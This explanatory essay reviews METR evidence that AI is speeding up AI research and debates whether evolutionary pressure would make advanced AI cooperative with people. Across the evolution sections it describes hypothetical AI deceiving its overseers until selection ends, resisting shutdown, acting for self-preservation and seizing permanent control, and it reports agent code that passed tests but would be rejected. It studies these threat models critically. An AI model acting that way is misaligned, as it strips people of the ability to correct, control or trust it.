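METR's estimate applies to tasks that someone can specify well and grade, which are also the tasks on which AI is easiest to train. Much of a laboratory's work is harder to specify and grade. Earlier in 2026, METR researchers examined code that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. A model could double its score on such a benchmark while doing much less to reduce the time people spend reviewing and fixing its work.

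This problem distorts the measured level of ability more than the measured change in it. If maintainers would have rejected half the code that passed the tests both before and after October 2025, the useful half would have grown at the same rate as the score. The benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration only if the gap between passing tests and doing useful work widened. That could have happened if Anthropic put more effort into training on tasks that a computer can grade.

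Benchmarks could also understate the acceleration. Many benchmarks in Anthropic's index are close to their maximum scores, so a much better model can gain only a few points. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. It lists errors in both directions among its limitations and doesn't claim to know which is larger.

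The people who changed their expectations most had tended to expect a smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong. Zvi thought the result was about what one should have expected. METR's own team knew the field well and had also expected a smaller speedup, so it is hard to dismiss the report as wishful thinking.

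### A one-time speed-up or a compounding loop

AI could double the pace of research without its feedback loop being strong enough to sustain an explosion. Suppose that every unit of progress people make leads to another half unit, because better AI helps with the next piece of research. That half unit leads to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of two units. Progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI and then stays at that speed.

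More generally, if the loop has strength k and k is below 1, it eventually makes progress 1 ÷ (1 − k) times as fast:

| Strength of the loop | Eventual speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

In September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and an eventual speed-up of no more than 1.25 times. METR's estimates suggest that the strength and speed-up are higher. If the pace of progress has doubled, and would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, then AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A loop with a strength of 0.4 would eventually produce that speed-up. But inferring a strength of 0.4 assumes that the speed-up has already reached its eventual level. A loop stronger than 1 that started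 only recently could also have produced a 1.7-fold speed-up so far.

One year of scores can't distinguish these possibilities very well. The table shows three invented patterns that all gain 29 index points in the first year, as Anthropic's models did.

| Points gained in each half-year | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 21.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
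| A lasting change to a faster pace | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| A compounding loop | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

A company releases a model every month or two and the models' scores are noisy, so results from the first two half-years could easily fit all three patterns. By the end of the fourth half-year, the patterns would be far apart. The answer may come sooner, because METR couldn't rule out a lot more acceleration within six months.

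Staff reports would be misleading about which pattern is under way. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to hold progress at a steady, though faster, pace. Staff could therefore report being 12 times as productive with AI, then 24 times, then 48, while the index kept rising at 29 points a year.

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself only if each index point raises research effort by about 15%. At that rate, effort would double every five points, or about every two months at the index's current pace. The self-reported productivity of Anthropic's staff did double within a few months. But research effort also depends on compute for experiments, so it must have risen less than productivity.

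Growth across the whole industry can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth accelerated largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. A chart of the best model from any company could also show acceleration if a fast-improving company overtook a slower one.

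If AI is speeding up its own development in a compounding loop, the effects should eventually appear outside benchmarks too. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Discoveries are much harder to train for than test scores, but they lag behind what the newest models can do, because a laboratory may use a model for months before anyone outside can.

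Davidson breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful labour. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second. On the third, he notes that reinforcement learning may have made progress easier for a while. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to attribute more of it to the third link, because the same effort would then have produced more progress.

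He takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Anthropic's training compute has kept growing throughout the period, and some new algorithms may work only at a larger scale. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips, and no leading company has held its compute constant long enough to see whether its progress would still speed up.

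## Would AI systems shaped by evolution inherit cooperation?

The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how the resulting AI would treat people. Some writers expect that AI to be cooperative because evolution made people cooperative. They rely on two independent arguments.

The inheritance argument is that AI picks up cooperative habits from the people who build it and the human writing it learns from. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum essay, makes the strong claim that a superintelligence developed from language models would carry the deep structure of human values. On this view, evolution shapes AI only indirectly, through its effects on humans.

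According to the selection argument, any systems that vary, reproduce and compete face the same pressure to cooperate as living things, so even an AI that had learned no habits from human data would come from a process that favours cooperation.

*We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a post on LessWrong, argues that ruthless AIs would probably win if many equally intelligent designs, picked at random, had to compete for survival. But companies are exploring only a tiny fraction of possible designs, so the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of today's models.

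### Vallstrom on sharing and wealth

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) starts from the view that morality evolved as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Vallstrom imagines four equally skilled hunter-gatherers who depend heavily on luck. Two share their food and two don't. When one sharer finds nothing, the other keeps him alive, and later their luck reverses. The two who don't share die one after the other. Luck can matter this much in practice, since Hadza hunters in Tanzania who went after large game in the wet season succeeded about once every 37 days.

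Sharing is beneficial because resources have diminishing returns. Another kilogram of meat is worth little to someone with a whole carcass, but it could save someone who has none. Vallstrom cites evidence that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. On that scale, a person with 100 units who gives 10 to a person with 1 loses about 0.1 in well-being, while the recipient gains 2.4. If they later change places and the favor is returned, both gain far more than they lose.

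He therefore predicts that cooperation will increase with wealth, and sees support for this in the long decline of violence and prejudice. But many other things changed over those centuries, and some of the experiments he cites suggest the opposite. When people divide a sum of money with a recipient who cannot reject the offer, they give away a smaller share as the sum grows.

Vallstrom thinks superintelligent AIs would face much the same pressure, and that their long lives might make them even more cooperative. He also concedes that their solutions could be "more discerning and complex" than biological ones. This is a significant concession, because a more discerning cooperator might help only those who can reciprocate.

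It's also doubtful that AIs would have diminishing returns on resources. A person can eat only so much, but an AI with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of itself. If selection rewards the number of copies, the last chip helps as much as the first. Vallstrom replies that copies take up space, so no population can grow exponentially forever, and that animals generally don't reproduce as fast as they can. Both are true, but neither would limit AIs much while plenty of chips and power stations remained to compete for.

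He also cites astronomical evidence, calculating that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonise the Milky Way in about half a million years, yet we see no sign that anyone has done it. This may be because superintelligent AIs exist and have no reason to expand, but we would also see no sign of colonisation if the galaxy were empty. Even an AI that stayed at home could have treated its makers terribly, and we would not be able to see it.

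### Hall's moral ladder

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall reached a similar conclusion earlier. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he argued against giving AI special rules for protecting people, because a more intelligent system would find loopholes or reprogram itself. He wanted an ethics that would be as valuable to the machines as to us.

In a 2006 talk, Hall said he expected selection to strongly favour self-interest once AIs began designing AIs. As long as engineers choose which designs to copy, they mostly select machines that work better. But when AIs do the designing, an AI motivated to get its own ideas into the next generation would have an advantage over one that wasn't.

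Hall thought self-interest could still lead to cooperation. He relied on tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which small programs repeatedly cooperated with or cheated each other. Programs with higher scores got more copies in the next generation, and over time cooperative programs took over.

Hall calls the pattern he saw in these results the moral ladder. At each stage, the most successful program tends to be slightly nicer than average. Very nice programs do well late in the process but "get eaten alive" if placed in an early population of cheats. An intelligent AI could learn this by reading about it and look for other AIs willing to cooperate. It could prove it was trustworthy by publishing the code that determines its goals.

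That proof would be much harder for today's AI. Hall had in mind a program whose goals someone could read, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights. Publishing the weights would let others test the model, but wouldn't show how it would behave in situations they hadn't tried.

### When cooperation pays

Axelrod's tournaments used a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives his payoffs, which are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

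| Your choice | Your points if the other player cooperates | Your points if the other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, cheating scores more whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 point each, although each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another round, and that each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. A player who always cooperates can expect

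3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

A player who cheats immediately gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, which means w is at least 0.5. When w is 0.5, both choices are worth 6 points. When w is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. When w is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3.

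This shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will start. When everyone else always cheats, cheating is the best reply. A small group of cooperators can still spread if its members play each other often enough. At a w of 0.9, two cooperators earn 30 points each, a cooperator who meets a cheat earns 9, and two cheats earn 10 each. While cooperators are rare, they do better than the cheats if more than one in 21 of their games is with another cooperator. This supports Hall's idea that AIs able to recognise trustworthy partners could prosper even among many cheats.

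But all of this depends on the threat of retaliation, which cuts the cheat's income from 5 points a round to 1. Suppose the victim is weaker and can only cut it to some higher number, p. The condition for cooperation becomes w ≥ 2/(5 − p):

| Cheat's points per round after retaliation | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | No chance below 100% is enough |

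If the victim can't retaliate and has to keep cooperating, the cheater gets 5 points every round and the victim gets nothing. With a 90% chance of another round each time, cheating earns an average of 50 points in total, compared with 30 for cooperating. In this case, the advantage of cheating grows the longer the game is likely to last.

Hall warns in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that AIs could differ in ability much more than people do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. The same reasoning applies to people dealing with a far more capable AI. Today they can retaliate by switching the system off or refusing to buy it. Neither would work against an AI that no longer needed people and had made itself impossible to switch off. If it took permanent control, it could also ensure that people never had another chance to retaliate.

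### Selection for selfishness

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used the theory of natural selection to argue the opposite. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that new ones resemble old ones and that some kinds spread more than others. AI meets all three conditions, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells.

Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must not get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and companies that use it will grow at the expense of those that don't. Dishonest AIs can therefore spread even if nobody wants them. He expects competition to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and are hard to shut down.

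Hendrycks thinks AIs might cooperate with each other, but he argues that the usual evolutionary causes of cooperation would leave people out. Favours make sense only between those who can return them, and selection for helping relatives would lead AIs to help other AIs. He and Hall both expect selection to produce self-interest, and both think AIs could cooperate among themselves. They disagree mainly about how this would affect people.

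### Breeders and their limits

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection doesn't always produce selfishness. They point out that dog breeding meets all three of the conditions that Hendrycks uses, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them reproduce. The result depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Those people could therefore select for honesty and obedience.

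Competition between companies doesn't necessarily undermine this. Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings. But farmers bred useful crops without understanding genetics, although they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

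Boudry and Friederich acknowledge several limits to the comparison. A domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could likewise develop AI to fight. If AIs started copying themselves without supervision, they would be like domestic animals gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's argument would then apply.

Deception is a more difficult problem. Breeders can select only for what they see, and an AI that understood the process could behave well until selection ended. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That's a fair reply to a purely evolutionary argument, but the selfishness could have another source. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to stay in operation, an argument their paper deliberately sets aside.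 Once a system had that motive, hiding it would help the system survive selection.

The domestication reply also weakens the case for cooperation that Vallstrom and Hall make. Dogs became gentle because breeders wanted gentle dogs, not because dogs played a repeated game against equals. As long as people control which AIs spread, the result depends on what people choose, and evolution adds no separate guarantee of cooperation. If people lose that control, evolution may favour cooperation among the AIs, but people can no longer insist on being included in it.

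A simulated market experiment shows how selection can produce a trait that nobody chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned the rules or saw their results.

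After 25 rounds, average accuracy across ten runs had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen to 10%. That market rewarded short answers, and agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. In a comparison group where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

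The experiment didn't test cooperation or selfishness, and real customers would stop paying full price for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. But they would find dishonesty much harder to notice. If honest agents cost more to run or close fewer sales, buyers could select against honesty without knowing it, which is much closer to what Hendrycks fears than to careful breeding.

### Experiments on cooperation among AI agents

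Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested cooperation more directly, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompting styles, then turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

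He then simulated selection in a population of 12 agents. Types of agent with higher scores reproduced more often, and their copies replaced other agents until everyone was of one type. He ran this 500 times under each set of conditions. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched by accident. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and prompting style:

| Starting population | Accidental moves | Runs won by aggressive agents | Runs won by cooperative agents |
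|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each type | None | 13% | 48% |
| 4 of each type | 10% | 29% | 37% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 42% | 31% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 65% | 18% |

If selection had no effect, each type would win in proportion to its starting numbers, so aggressive agents in the top row would win 33% of the time. They won far less often because their opponents retaliated. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned just over 1 point a round against every type of opponent, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 when playing each other.

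In the bottom row, selection made almost no difference. Aggressive agents made up 67% of the starting population and won 65% of the runs, while cooperative agents made up 17% and won 18%. Accidental moves can set off retaliation against a player who meant to cooperate, so cooperators lose much of their advantage. This is weak support for the idea that evolution reliably produces cooperation, since real AI systems would make mistakes and might start out among mostly aggressive agents.

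The models wrote aggressive strategies because Zúñiga Bolívar asked for them, so his results don't show how any model would behave without that instruction. The results did differ widely between models. In the worst conditions, aggressive agents won up to 77% of runs with strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but as few as 52% with strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative, as Zúñiga Bolívar notes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their evolutionary tournaments, in which models chose their own moves, almost 32,000 in all. The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, the chance of another round was 25%, well below the one half needed to sustain cooperation with Axelrod's payoffs.

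In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, ten generations of AI agents played a game about donating to others. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed unreliably with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. The agents in each group faced the same kind of selection, so their training probably mattered a great deal. However, the experiment had no comparison group without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models tend to rewrite strategies.

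These results fit the inheritance argument better than the selection argument, but inherited cooperation doesn't look very dependable. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donation game, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. The games were different, so the comparison is rough. In a larger study with hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse results for the group. All of these models learned from human writing, and if their cooperation came only from that, they should differ less than they do. Much must depend on how each company trains its models afterwards, and companies can change that training.

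### Cooperation that leaves people out

AIs that cooperate perfectly with each other could still treat people badly. People cooperate with each other and still mistreat animals, and companies in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense.

One experiment suggests that cooperation among AIs could depend on having outsiders to compete with. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma within groups that also competed against each other. For two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperation held up only when the agents met repeatedly and their groups were in competition. The models were small and the groups contained only AIs. But if AIs came to treat themselves as one group and people as another, the same mechanism would strengthen cooperation among the AIs but not their cooperation with people.

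Hall's economic reason for including people is comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Likewise, an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything.

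But trading with Joe saves you only half an hour a day. If taking over his workshop would gain you more than that, you would do better to take it, unless Joe or the police could stop you. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people instead of ignoring them. It doesn't, though, give the AI a reason to leave them land and electricity it could use itself, so someone would still have to be able to retaliate if the AI took those resources.

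Hall's other reason is the inheritance argument again, which doesn't depend on retaliation. He says AIs will be made entirely of human ideas, without our animal heritage, and that builders could choose the best of those ideas. This could protect people who have nothing to trade, because someone who has learned to care about others doesn't stop caring when those people become useless. But human writing also contains a lot of advice on how to lie and win wars, so the builders would have to choose well.

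They would also have to train AI to live with others. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* that most AI research instead develops agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once these agents are in use, though, people and other systems react to them, and the world no longer matches the one they trained in. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that an extremely capable problem-solver built this way would probably not be cooperative.

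### What a fast takeoff leaves of the argument

Selection can favour cooperation, for example through repeated dealings or help for relatives, but only in a population where some variants spread more than others. An overnight takeoff might not provide such a population. Chalmers's route to superintelligence takes 49 generations, and if one project went through them in a night, each generation could consist of a single system that is replaced by its successor. There would then be no rival variants to select from, and no equals that could punish the system for cheating.

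A fast takeoff weakens Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would favor selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI improving itself would choose its changes with foresight, so blind selection wouldn't be the main worry. The AI might still be dangerous because of the goals it started with or acquired along the way.

Hall's optimism depends on a slow takeoff. He expected about a decade to pass between the first truly general self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control. That would leave time for many AIs of similar ability to deal with each other and with us. He allowed for one exception, a simple learning algorithm that would run on ordinary computers. Byrnes now expects something close to that.

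A takeoff lasting several months would be somewhere in between. A company might run millions of AI researchers, but they could all be copies of one model. Copies that share the same goals have a reason to help each other. But cooperating among themselves would teach them nothing about cooperating with anyone else. The company could also breed its AIs deliberately, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with coding agents, but this would select for whatever its tests rewarded. If several companies' AIs remained about equally capable, they would at least have equals to deal with. People would have influence only while they could still switch the systems off.

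A fast takeoff weakens the inheritance argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on there being many generations. The first AI capable of improving itself would already have whatever habits its training had given it. For the argument to hold, those habits would have to last through every later change, including training on AI-generated data.

Hall suggests starting with traits that an AI would want to keep as it improved, such as an understanding of game theory and the ability to prove itself trustworthy. This works well while the AI benefits from its partners' trust. But an AI that understood game theory would also know that it had nothing to gain from being trustworthy towards people who couldn't retaliate. For cooperation to survive a fast takeoff, the AI would have to value people for their own sake before it became strong enough not to need them.
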